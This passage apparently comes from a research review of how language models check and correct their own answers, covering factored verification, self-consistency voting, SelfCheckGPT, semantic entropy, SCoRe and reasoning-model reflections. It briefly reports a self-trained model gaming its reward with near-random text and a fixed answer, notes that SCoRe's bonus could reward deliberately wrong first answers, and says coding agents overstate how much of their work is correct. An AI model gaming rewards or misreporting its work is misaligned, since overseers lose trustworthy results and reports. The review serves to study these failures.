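The first test of the method used 4,000 items from HaluEval, a benchmark that pairs faithful summaries with ones containing a subtle hallucination. GPT-4 classified 76.2% correctly when it checked each claim separately, compared with 75.5% when it reasoned about the summary as a whole. ChatGPT's accuracy rose more, from 61.2% to 71.2%. When ChatGPT listed and checked all the claims in a single prompt, it reached only 63.3%, so most of its gain came from checking them separately.

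The main experiment used 200 research questions from Elicit's users. For each question, a model summarised eight abstracts and cited a paper for each claim. A model then checked each sentence that had a citation against the abstracts it cited. The critiques of unsupported sentences went into a prompt to revise the summary.

| Model | Hallucinations per summary, before | Hallucinations per summary, after |
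|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| Claude 2 | 1.55 | 0.95 |
| Claude Instant | 1.57 | 1.24 |

These figures are two thirds of what the automatic check reported, because George and Stuhlmüller inspected about 100 of GPT-4's verdicts and agreed with only 66% of its objections. They agreed every time it accepted a claim, so the figures are adjusted for false alarms but not for missed errors. The inspection may have overlooked some of the errors GPT-4 missed. According to Elicit's *Factored Verification*, an online summary of the study, people at first missed over half of the true hallucinations and found them only after reading the model's reasoning.

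When GPT-4 critiqued and revised its summary as a whole, the reported number of hallucinations rose from 1.55 to 2.13. This comparison favours the factored method, because the ordinary critique prompt specified "VERY harsh long and detailed" feedback, which encourages false objections. The factored method also leaves a summary unchanged if it finds no errors.

The choice of judge matters even more. George and Stuhlmüller published results for several combinations of ChatGPT and GPT-4, from which we can calculate how much the reported hallucinations changed:

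| Summary by | Critique by | Judged by the model that wrote the critique | Judged by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | −32% | +10% |
| ChatGPT | GPT-4 | −49% | −12% |
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | −56% | −23% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | −67% | not tested |

The model that wrote the critique always judged the revised summaries to be better, probably because revision fixed the errors it could detect and left the ones it couldn't. When ChatGPT revised its own summaries using its own critiques, GPT-4 found no improvement. No independent judge checked GPT-4's success with its own critiques. The main results for ChatGPT and GPT-4 average over both models as critic and judge, so they partly measure correction with another model's help.

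### Checking single claims from memory in 2026

Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, tested how well newer models judge single claims, using nine datasets of claims from people, templates and language models. Three small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, had an average AUROC of 0.72 from memory and 0.775 when they also saw five search results. GPT-4.1 reached 0.84 from memory, which means that, ignoring ties, it would rate the false claim above the true one in about 16% of pairs containing one of each.

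These figures may overstate how well self-correction works, because most of the claims came from other sources, and a model tends to rate its own errors as more plausible than other errors.

Training can make the check part of a model's normal behaviour. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (*Do I Really Know?*, 2026) trained models with 2 to 12 billion parameters to answer a trivia question, ask themselves a related question, answer the original again and compare the two answers. If they conflict, the model declines to answer. In the training examples, the model had answered the related question without seeing its first answer. The researchers excluded false answers from the training signal so the model would learn to check them without learning to repeat them.

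On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, one version of this training cut Gemma-2-9B's wrong answers from 22.0% to 9.7% of all questions, while its right answers fell from 77.0% to 74.3%, a much smaller loss than in the Wikidata lists. The training needed reference answers, though the finished model works without them. The model mostly learned when not to answer, which is useful but doesn't supply the missing fact.

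### When splitting the answer causes errors

Splitting an answer into claims can introduce errors. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, found four kinds: claims that lose essential context, ambiguous claims, needless fragments and changes of meaning. One text in their study lists the factors that will determine the success of the Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft. One method produced the claim "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which doesn't identify the aircraft. Another method left out all the factors.

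Hu and colleagues also compared checking whole claims with checking their parts, using evidence from Wikipedia or Google. On claims from Wikipedia, splitting raised a weak checker's balanced accuracy from 54.8% to at most 56.9%. (Balanced accuracy gives supported and unsupported claims equal weight, so guessing scores 50%.) A stronger checker fell from 80.0% to between 71.1% and 76.8%, depending on the splitting method. A strong checker can already handle complex claims, so splitting them helps little, and badly split parts still cause errors. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4's performance, at two to four times the cost.

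A model can sometimes repair a bad split of an answer into claims. On a set of ChatGPT responses, using the most finely divided claims lowered GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy from 65.3% to 57.9%. After a model found and repaired faults in the split, balanced accuracy rose to 67.0%.

Newer systems often split ordinary text into claims well. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers inspected 410 claims and found one that misstated the original text and 13 that made no sense without it. *VetScore* (2026), which checks answers about veterinary medicine, had problems splitting 11 of 120 passages. Five of these problems slightly changed the meaning, but correcting all 11 hardly affected the average score.

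Checking claim by claim can still go wrong on harder claims. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) reports that splitting numerical claims into smaller questions lowered accuracy, mainly because some questions led the model to reason about side issues. The evidence also has to match the parts. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), mistaken verdicts on the parts did moderate harm when each part had its own evidence, but much more when all the parts shared the evidence for the whole claim.

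One remedy for lost context is to check each claim alongside the original text, as in DnDScore, a method described in *The Decomposition Tax* (2026). But when a model is checking its own answer from memory, this would show it the draft that a factored check is meant to hide. A safer option is to rewrite each claim so it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "its performance" with "the Su-57's performance".

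Rewriting a draft as separate claims can also hide an error. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes models that replace what the text says with what they remember as they split it. If the draft says Hillary Clinton was born in New York but the model extracts the claim that she was born in Chicago, the claim will pass and the error will stay in the draft. The paper raises this possibility but doesn't measure how often it affects the final verdict.

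### Missing facts and misleading combinations

Checking the claims in an answer can't reveal what the answer leaves out. The Wikidata questions typically had about 600 known answers each, but precision is only the share of listed names that are correct, so a model could reach 100% by keeping a single correct name. *Beyond Precision* (2026) therefore also measures how many relevant facts a response includes, giving more weight to important ones. Omissions can mislead even when every claim is true. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) gives the example of a response that presents only one side of conflicting evidence.

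True claims can also combine into a false story. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives an example in which Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and she later goes out with John. If the story is retold with the outing first, the outing seems to have provoked the violence, although each event really happened.

The researchers built 1,303 sets of such stories from summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, when it checked the stories fact by fact with FActScore, and 0.64 when it compared the whole story with the source. Adding claims about the order of events to the check helped, but someone has to anticipate which relationships matter, and causes, contrasts and conditions can be just as important as order.

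### False beliefs that return in every question

Asking about a claim separately catches an error only if the model's answer differs from the draft. If the model consistently answers that Clinton was born in New York, a factored check will confirm the error. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models give some false answers with unusually high confidence and stick to them when asked to reassess.

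In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these errors from ones that a new question might expose. They asked questions in up to 30 wordings and varied the instructions and sampling settings. They call a confident error a *semantic illusion* if any of these changes produces the right answer, and a *confabulation* if none does and the model never expresses doubt. The labels depend on how many wordings researchers try, since another wording could always produce the right answer.

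In a re-evaluation of 14 existing methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations, those for reducing them worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations. Even semantic illusions were often hard to correct. For a typical one, only 17% of the rewordings led Gemma to the right answer, and only 13% led Llama to it. A factored check can still catch such an error if the second answer is wrong in a different way, but the mismatch doesn't reveal the right answer.

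A model needs outside evidence to correct facts it never learned properly. In the biography test, Chain-of-Verification scored higher overall than PerplexityAI, which uses web search (71.4% to 61.6%), but PerplexityAI did better on very rare facts.

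## Does asking the same question several times reveal hallucinations?

When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, they got three different dates, each of which would have looked like a fact by itself. A model that has learned a fact tends to repeat it each time it is asked, while one that is guessing often gives different answers. Disagreement between answers is therefore a sign of hallucination. Detectors that look for this disagreement catch many invented facts but miss errors that the model repeats every time.

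### When voting corrects errors and when it entrenches them

The simplest use of repeated samples is self-consistency, which returns the most common answer. According to *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), it originally raised accuracy on GSM8K by 17.9 percentage points.

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering any question correctly, its samples are independent, and all its wrong answers to a question are the same. For an odd number of samples $n$, the majority is right with probability

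$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,0.6^k\,0.4^{\,n-k}$$

If a model has a 60% chance of being right on every question, the chance that at least two of three independent samples are right is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648. A second model could also average 60% by having a 90% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 30% chance on the rest.

| Samples | 60% on every question | 90% on half, 30% on the other half |
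|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 68% | 58% |
| 11 | 75% | 54% |
| 21 | 83% | 51% |
| 101 | 98% | 50% |

Voting makes the second model worse because it helps little on questions the model usually gets right and removes the model's occasional successes on the others. With 21 samples, accuracy on the harder half falls from 30% to 3%. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that, in general, a wrong answer that is more probable than the right one will beat it with enough samples. The right answer can still win with a probability below 50%. At 30%, for example, it would beat seven different wrong answers at 10% each.

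Voting often lowers the chance of a right answer on hard questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), it did so on 56.6% of 198 GPQA problems for one small model and on 65.7% for another. Strong models make few mistakes for voting to correct. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models law school admission questions and found that taking five samples made no meaningful difference. The best models were already right about 97–99% of the time.

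### SelfCheckGPT

Voting works for short answers that are easy to count. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, applied the same idea to whole passages:

1. The model writes a passage at temperature 0.
2. It responds to the same prompt 20 more times at temperature 1.
3. A comparison method scores each sentence of the passage against each new sample. With most methods, 0 means the sample supports the sentence and 1 means it doesn't.
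4. The average over the 20 samples is the sentence's hallucination score.

If 14 of the 20 samples fail to support a sentence, for example, its score is 0.7.

The researchers tried five comparison methods. The first, BERTScore, measures how similar the sentence is to the closest sentence in each sample. The second generates multiple-choice questions about the sentence and checks whether the passage and the sample lead to the same answers. The third uses word counts to check for words that rarely appear in the samples. The fourth uses a small model trained to recognise contradictions, and the fifth asks a language model whether the sample supports the sentence.

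They tested these methods on 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3, mostly about people. Human annotators found false information in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if a method finds most of the target sentences (either the false ones or the accurate ones) without flagging many others. Random scoring would get about the percentage of target sentences, which is 73 for false sentences and 27 for accurate ones. The last column shows how closely the scores for whole passages matched human judgements.

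| Method | Finding false sentences | Finding accurate sentences | Correlation with people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's average token probability | 83.2 | 54.0 | 57.0 |
| BERTScore | 82.0 | 44.2 | 58.2 |
| Question answering | 84.3 | 48.1 | 61.1 |
| Rarest word | 85.6 | 58.5 | 64.7 |
| Contradiction model | 92.5 | 66.1 | 74.1 |
| Asking a language model | 93.4 | 67.1 | 78.3 |

Most of the sentences were false, which made the score of 93.4 easier to reach. A harder test was to find completely invented sentences in passages that were not entirely made up. The best method scored 53.2 on this test, compared with 29.7 for random scores. Comparing the sentences with the real Wikipedia paragraph raised the result to 65.3, so outside evidence still helped a lot.

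The best method also used ChatGPT to compare GPT-3's passages. When GPT-3 made the comparisons itself, using four samples, the correlation with people's judgments was 73.1%, versus 76.5% for ChatGPT, so most of the result doesn't depend on a second model.

The best method takes a lot of computation. Passages averaged eight sentences, and checking one took 20 extra passages and about 160 yes-or-no questions. Four extra passages gave almost the same correlation as 20, and using the contradiction model avoids having to ask a large model the yes-or-no questions.

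### Semantic entropy

A model can state the same fact in different words. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) therefore measured how much a model's answers vary in meaning. Their method samples ten answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates the entropy over the groups. Two answers belong in the same group if, in the context of the question, whenever either is true, the other must be too.

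One of their examples is the drug sotorasib, which targets a mutant protein called KRAS G12C. A model sometimes names G12D instead. Suppose ten samples give these answers:

| Meaning | Samples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C | 6 | 0.6 |
| KRAS G12D | 3 | 0.3 |
| KRAS, with no mutation named | 1 | 0.1 |

The last answer gets its own group because "KRAS G12C" entails "KRAS", but not the reverse. If $p_c$ is the share of samples in group $c$, the semantic entropy is

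$$-\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c = 0.44+0.52+0.33 \approx 1.30\text{ bits}$$

The semantic entropy would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and 3.32 if each meant something different. This version only counts the answers with each meaning. The standard version weights them by the probabilities the model gave them, and the two performed similarly.

Semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning, predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790 (0.5 is chance) across 30 combinations of models and question sets. Entropy without this grouping scored 0.691. Asking the model whether its answer was true, with its other samples and some worked examples in the prompt, scored 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's hidden states scored 0.687.

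The grouping step can make mistakes. Asked when BSkyB's digital service was launched, Llama 2 70B sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these answers in different groups and flagged a correct answer as a likely hallucination.

Farquhar and colleagues call an error a confabulation if it is arbitrary, meaning that another sample could easily give a different answer. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* uses the word in almost the opposite sense, for errors that persist however the question is reworded. Semantic entropy isn't designed to catch these persistent errors.

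### Errors that models repeat every time

Agreement between samples measures how stable an answer is, not whether it is true. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called an error self-consistent if the model's greedy answer was wrong and 15 further samples all meant the same thing. As Qwen and Llama models grew from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer. Self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so, and therefore made up a growing share of errors.

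The researchers tested detectors separately on the two kinds of error, using four models and two sets of factual questions. The table shows the range of AUROCs.

| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
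| The same, with a second model's hidden states | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

Semantic entropy measures disagreement among a model's answers, so almost by definition it fails on self-consistent errors, where the answers agree. It can even do worse than chance, because some right answers vary and so look less certain than these errors. Asking the model directly worked better on these errors, but still not well.

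Estimates of how common these repeated errors are depend on the model, the definition and the number of samples. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) reports that Llama 3 8B gave identical answers in all ten samples for about 12% of its hallucinations on one question set. *HACK* (2025) reports high certainty in 9% to 43% of hallucinations where the model had the relevant knowledge. A wrong answer with a probability of 90% will appear in all of 15 samples about a fifth of the time, so some errors that seem fixed would vary if researchers took more samples.

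Widespread misconceptions are one likely source of errors that a model repeats each time it is asked. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes of the model's hidden states.

High agreement can also mislead on difficult questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples, 50 per question, collected by 53 participants in a graduate computer science course. On GPQA, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but about as accurate. When its samples agreed that strongly, the majority answer was wrong 39% of the time if the model answered directly and 28% if it reasoned step by step. Part of the agreement came from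 the order of the options, which suggests that the models favoured certain positions.

Reasoning makes the remaining errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, which keeps the weights the same. If $n$ samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give answer $a$, the chance that two wrong samples match is

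$$C=\sum_a\frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

If four of five wrong samples answer 12 and one answers 15, $C$ is 12/20, or 0.6. Across two models and five benchmarks, reasoning raised the average $C$ in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model on MATH. But it also cut the share of problems where fewer than half the samples were right from 37% to 14%. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so voting helped about as much with reasoning as without it.

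The difference between agreement and truth is clearest when a model is trained to agree with itself. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems by rewarding answers that matched the majority answer among its own samples. At first this worked about as well as training with the answer key, and accuracy on new competition problems roughly doubled. With longer training on one of the datasets, accuracy collapsed. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question, which earned it the full reward.

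### Temperature, long answers and several right answers

Every detector of this kind depends on the sampling settings. At a temperature of 0 the samples are identical, so even a guess has an entropy of 0. If a model gives two one-token answers probabilities of 70% and 30% at a temperature of 1, the entropy is 0.88 bits, but it falls to 0.62 bits at a temperature of 0.5. At a very high temperature, even answers the model knows would vary. Farquhar and colleagues did not find their method particularly sensitive to the sampling details, but a cut-off chosen at one temperature may not work at another.

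In long answers, an early false claim can make later ones look certain. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured semantic entropy on false claims by four Qwen3 models. Entropy was 28–34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first in a run, and these follow-on claims were nearly four times as common. This fits the earlier finding that models continue naturally from their own mistakes. Asking about each claim separately, without showing the model its draft, should help. Farquhar and colleagues did this with 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people. Their method separated true claims from false ones better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

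Some questions have several right answers. If a user asks for one of the two main factions in the English Civil War, five samples might name the Royalists and five the Parliamentarians. All ten are right, but the semantic entropy is 1 bit. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, wrote 539 questions in three versions: one with a single right answer, one with several, and one too vague to answer without clarification. They measured how well 16 methods chose answers to reject, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy scored 0.589 on questions with one right answer, 0.429 on those with several, and 0.444 on a mix of single-answer and vague questions. All 16 methods did worse on the multiple-answer questions and on the mix than on the single-answer questions alone.

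If a model interprets a vague question the same way every time and never asks what the user meant, repeating the question can fail to reveal a misunderstanding. Vague questions can also cause false alarms. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes a question about the number of levels in a game, where both 256 and 21 are valid, depending on which levels count. A detector trained on semantic entropy put the chance of an error at 73.8%.

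### Cheaper and better detectors

Generating ten samples takes about ten times as much compute as generating one answer, and comparing their meanings takes more. If the developer has access to the probability of a single answer, using it takes almost no extra compute. In the tests by Goloburda and colleagues, this probability scored 0.580 on questions with one right answer, almost as high as semantic entropy. But in the tests by Tan and colleagues, it was always worse than semantic entropy at detecting errors that vary between samples. It was usually better on self-consistent errors, but even there its AUROC was at most about 0.63, so it isn't a reliable detector by itself.

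Probes also take little compute to run, but they need labelled examples for training. The version that uses a second model needs one pass through that model and no extra samples. It works because different models often repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

Models' errors are not always independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and the majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) uses the term "shared-error floor" for cases in which all the models agree on one wrong answer. No measure of agreement can detect these errors.

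Li and colleagues instead trained the model that gives the answers to express the same correct answer in many ways. Its right answers then varied mainly in wording, while its wrong ones varied more in meaning. On TriviaQA, this raised the AUROC of semantic entropy for Llama 3 8B from 0.778 to as much as 0.816, while ordinary training on correct answers made no difference. But on Natural Questions, ordinary training raised it from 0.676 to 0.745, and the best version of the new method reached only 0.752.

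### Why withholding works better than repair

Like a critique, new samples can't add information about the truth that the question and the model's weights lack. But they do show how likely the model is to give a different answer, which the text of a single answer doesn't show. If a model gives three different birthdays for the same person, at least two are wrong, which is enough reason to withhold all three, even though the samples don't reveal the real date.

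Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and its samples agree on 60 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. If it answers only when its samples agree, it gives 70 answers, 60 of them right, so accuracy among the answers it gives rises from 70% to about 86%. It withholds 20 wrong answers but also 10 right ones, and it still gives 10 wrong answers.

To repair the 20 withheld errors, the model would have to produce the right answers and recognise them. Models can sometimes produce them. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) reports that in 16% to 47% of hallucinated outputs, depending on the model, the right answer had a probability of at least 20% at the decisive point. If each final answer also had a 20% chance of being right, ten samples would include a right answer about 89% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions on the Colombian law test, at least one of the 15 models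 gave the right answer.

Picking out the right answer is much harder. Althoubi found that when fewer than half of a model's eight samples were right, the vote chose the right answer only 10% of the time for reasoning models and 14% for the others. Giving more weight to samples with stronger signs of confidence was not significantly better than a plain vote in any of 280 combinations of method, model and dataset. A method that overrules the vote can also replace right answers with wrong ones, so *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) counts those separately from the answers it corrects.

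Farquhar and colleagues suggest using high entropy as a signal to decline a question, warn the user or start a search. Of these, only the search can supply a fact the model never learned.

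## Have models trained to reason learned to correct themselves?

Models trained to reason have learned to correct themselves to some extent. Training can stop a model from abandoning right answers, and a model trained to grade proofs can find real faults in its own proofs. But training for reasoning mostly improves the first answer, and coding agents still greatly overestimate how much of their finished work is correct.

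### Why examples of corrections aren't enough

An obvious way to teach self-correction is to train a model on examples of it. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH problems. They had the model answer each problem and then review its answer. In one version, they trained it on the cases where it corrected a wrong answer. In another, they trained it on wrong answers paired with right answers to the same problem. They also tried adding examples in which a right answer stayed right.

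The table compares these versions with SCoRe, the method they developed next. The paper gives corrected and spoiled answers as shares of all problems, so the last two columns convert these shares to error correction and error introduction rates.

| Training | First answer right (%) | Right after review (%) | Wrong answers corrected (%) | Right answers spoiled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 10 | 30 |
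| Own successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 12 | 35 |
| The same, plus right answers kept | 53.6 | 54.0 | 6 | 4 |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 11 | 7 |
| The same, plus right answers kept | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 14.5 | 2.3 |

When every training example contained a successful correction, the model learned to change its answers but not when to keep them. When the training data also included examples of right answers, it stopped changing its answers at all.

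One of the two causes Kumar and colleagues identified is that the training examples contain the original model's mistakes, while the trained model makes different ones. As training on the pairs went on, the model corrected more of the original model's errors but fewer of its own. With code, training on pairs raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's success at repairing another model's programs from 47.3% to 59.8%, but the trained model's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3% when it reviewed its own programs.

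The other cause is that a model can do well in training by giving its best answer first and then repeating it. Ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts had the same problem. On the training problems, a correct first answer gets as much reward as a later correction, and the model soon stopped changing its answers.

### How SCoRe trains a model to revise

SCoRe has the model practise on its own mistakes, in two stages. The first stage rewards only the second answer and penalises any change in how the model writes its first. If $r(y_2)$ is 1 when the second answer is right and 0 otherwise, training maximises the average of

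$$r(y_2)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(y_1\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)\big)$$

The second term measures how far the probabilities of first answers have moved from those of the original model, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The model can't increase its reward by giving a better first answer, so it has to learn to revise that answer into a better one.

The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for progress:

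$$r(y_1)+r(y_2)+\alpha\big(r(y_2)-r(y_1)\big)$$

With $\alpha = 2$, for example, correcting a wrong answer earns 3 points, keeping a right one earns 2, and changing a right one to a wrong one loses 1. A smaller penalty still discourages large changes to the model.

If $\alpha$ is above 1, a model could in principle learn to get the first answer wrong because doing so would increase its reward. That doesn't seem to have happened on MATH, where first answers improved. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, first-answer accuracy fell slightly, from 53.7% to 52.4%, or about two problems.

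The paper's headline result on MATH is a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction. Before training, the model's accuracy fell by 11.2 points when it reviewed its answers, and after training it rose by 4.4 points. Of the improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 points came from fixing more wrong answers. On 500 test problems, the trained model corrected 29 answers and spoiled 7.

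The gain was larger on HumanEval, where review raised the model's accuracy from 52.4% to 64.6%, even though it saw no test results. The model corrected about 25 incorrect programs and broke about 5 correct ones.

SCoRe's final accuracy on MATH was 64.4%, 2.6 points higher than the 61.8% reached by training the model only to give a good first answer, but SCoRe needs a second call. Kumar and colleagues also compared review with voting, using 32 solutions per problem for each method. A majority vote over 32 separate answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while a vote over 16 answers that the model had each reviewed once raised it by 10.5. Few studies of self-correction include this comparison, and here reviewing answers helped more than generating extra ones. But the model was trained for only one round of review, so further rounds may help less.

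### Checking learned from rewards for right answers

SCoRe rewards correction explicitly. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero that learned to check its work without such a reward. The researchers trained a base model on mathematics, programming and logic. A program rewarded each response for a correct final result and for putting the reasoning in one part and the answer in another. The model DeepSeek-R1 went through further stages, including training on examples of readable reasoning.

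For each question, the model wrote 16 responses, and training compared them with one another. If $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, its *advantage* is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are right and score 1, and the rest score 0. The right ones have an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training makes all the text in the right responses more likely, including any checking or backtracking. If responses that recheck a step are right more often, rechecking becomes more common without anyone asking for it.

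The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its use of words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" rose five- to sevenfold, partly because its responses became much longer. "Wait" was rare until late in training and became common after about step 8,000. The researchers doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200, which may have contributed.

The paper's best-known example is an "aha moment" in an algebra problem. The model interrupts itself with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts again. The steps it had already written were correct, and the new attempt begins with the same step as the first. The excerpt shows that the model has learned to restart, but not that it had found an error.

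A model trained this way gets no feedback while it answers a user's question, so any checking it does is intrinsic. But it does depend on outside information in the sense that answer keys and program tests shaped its weights. This is compatible with the data processing inequality, which limits how much information a model can get from the question and its weights. Training changes the weights and can also teach the model to make better use of what they already contain.

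### What reflections do to the first answer

In a long chain of reasoning, a model often reaches an answer well before the end and then keeps checking. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured what this checking adds. They collected 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems, and used another model to find every point where a response reached a possible answer. They counted everything after the first possible answer as reflection.

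More than 90% of reflections kept the previous answer or gave another correct one. In most cases, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The next table shows averages across the five sets for five of the models.

| Model | First answer right (%) | Final answer right (%) | Net share of errors removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1 | 90.6 | 14 |
| Magistral Small | 82.0 | 85.0 | 17 |
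| Qwen3-8B | 81.2 | 84.7 | 19 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3 | 82.4 | 15 |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8 | 81.2 | 11 |

The 2% figure understates how useful reflection is, because most first answers were already right. Reflection removed 11–19% of these models' errors (last column). For the other three models, all trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 models, it removed 7–8%.

Reflection also did little harm. Final answers were more accurate than first answers in 35 of the 40 combinations of model and problem set, and less accurate in only three, by at most 2.1 points. This is a clear improvement on the prompted reviews of 2023, which often made more right answers wrong than they corrected.

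These numbers are approximate. Human reviewers judged about 6% of a sample of extracted answers to be faulty, and a faulty extraction could make a correct first attempt look wrong. The method also misses any error that a model corrects before its first answer. The models took longer to reach a first answer on harder problems, so the study may have missed more of their checking there.

The models reflected less on harder problems, where they needed it more. Magistral reached a possible answer 9.3 times per response on MATH problems, which it nearly always solved, but only 3.9 times on the harder 2024 AIME. On average, it used 9,465 tokens to reach its first answer and another 6,477 afterwards. When Kang and colleagues cut Qwen3-8B's reflections short, the model used 24.5% fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 81.8%. That is almost a fifth more errors, though they present the loss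 as modest.

They also found that reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of two models' first answers by 4.6 and 7.7 points, while the extra gain from reflection grew by only 0.3 and 0.1. Training smaller models on responses with more reflection made them more accurate too, but almost entirely by improving their first answers. It made no difference whether the example responses contained successful corrections or only confirmations. Kang and colleagues suggest that a response with many reflections shows the model several ways to solve the same problem.

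Even rewarding the reflections alone mostly improves first attempts. In *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025) had models write a reflection after each failure and try again. If the second attempt succeeded, training rewarded only the reflection. In a test where models chose a software tool and filled in its settings, first-attempt accuracy rose by almost 8 points on average across four models. The gain from reflecting and retrying grew only from 3.5 to 4.7 points. A program also compared each response with the correct one and flagged failures to the model, so these second attempts weren't intrinsic self-correction.

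### Olympiad proofs checked by the model that wrote them

The strongest results for self-checking come from mathematical proofs. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a procedure for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students that requires full proofs. One model does all the work, without web search, code or other tools:

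1. It writes a solution, then reviews and improves it.
2. In a separate prompt, it acts as a grader and lists errors and gaps.
3. It can go through this list and remove objections that are mistaken.
4. It revises the solution, which goes back to the grader.
5. The system accepts a solution only if it passes the grader five times.

The grading prompt includes an example of a serious error, the claim that $A > B$ and $C > D$ imply $A - C > B - D$. This fails for 5 > 4 and 3 > 1, because 5 - 3 is less than 4 - 1. The prompt also includes an instruction that the model should not fix any errors it finds.

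If a grader missed an error 30% of the time and its checks were independent, the error would survive five checks about once in 400 attempts. An error that the grader always missed would still get through. Huang and Yang found that their grader rarely missed serious errors, but they didn't measure how often it did.

The procedure solved five of the six problems from 2025 with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. The same models had scored 21% to 38% when MathArena, a project that evaluates models on recent competitions, had each one write 32 solutions and choose the best. All three failed on Problem 6, where Gemini's attempted proof relied on a false claim about how tiles can be placed.

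Huang and Yang helped Gemini in several ways. They wrote detailed prompts for this kind of contest, and in the first experiments they also told it to use induction on Problem 1 and analytic geometry on Problem 2. Gemini later solved both problems without these hints, using more computation. Huang and Yang ran the whole procedure repeatedly until it produced a correct solution. They published the proofs in full, and these are the main evidence that the solutions are correct.

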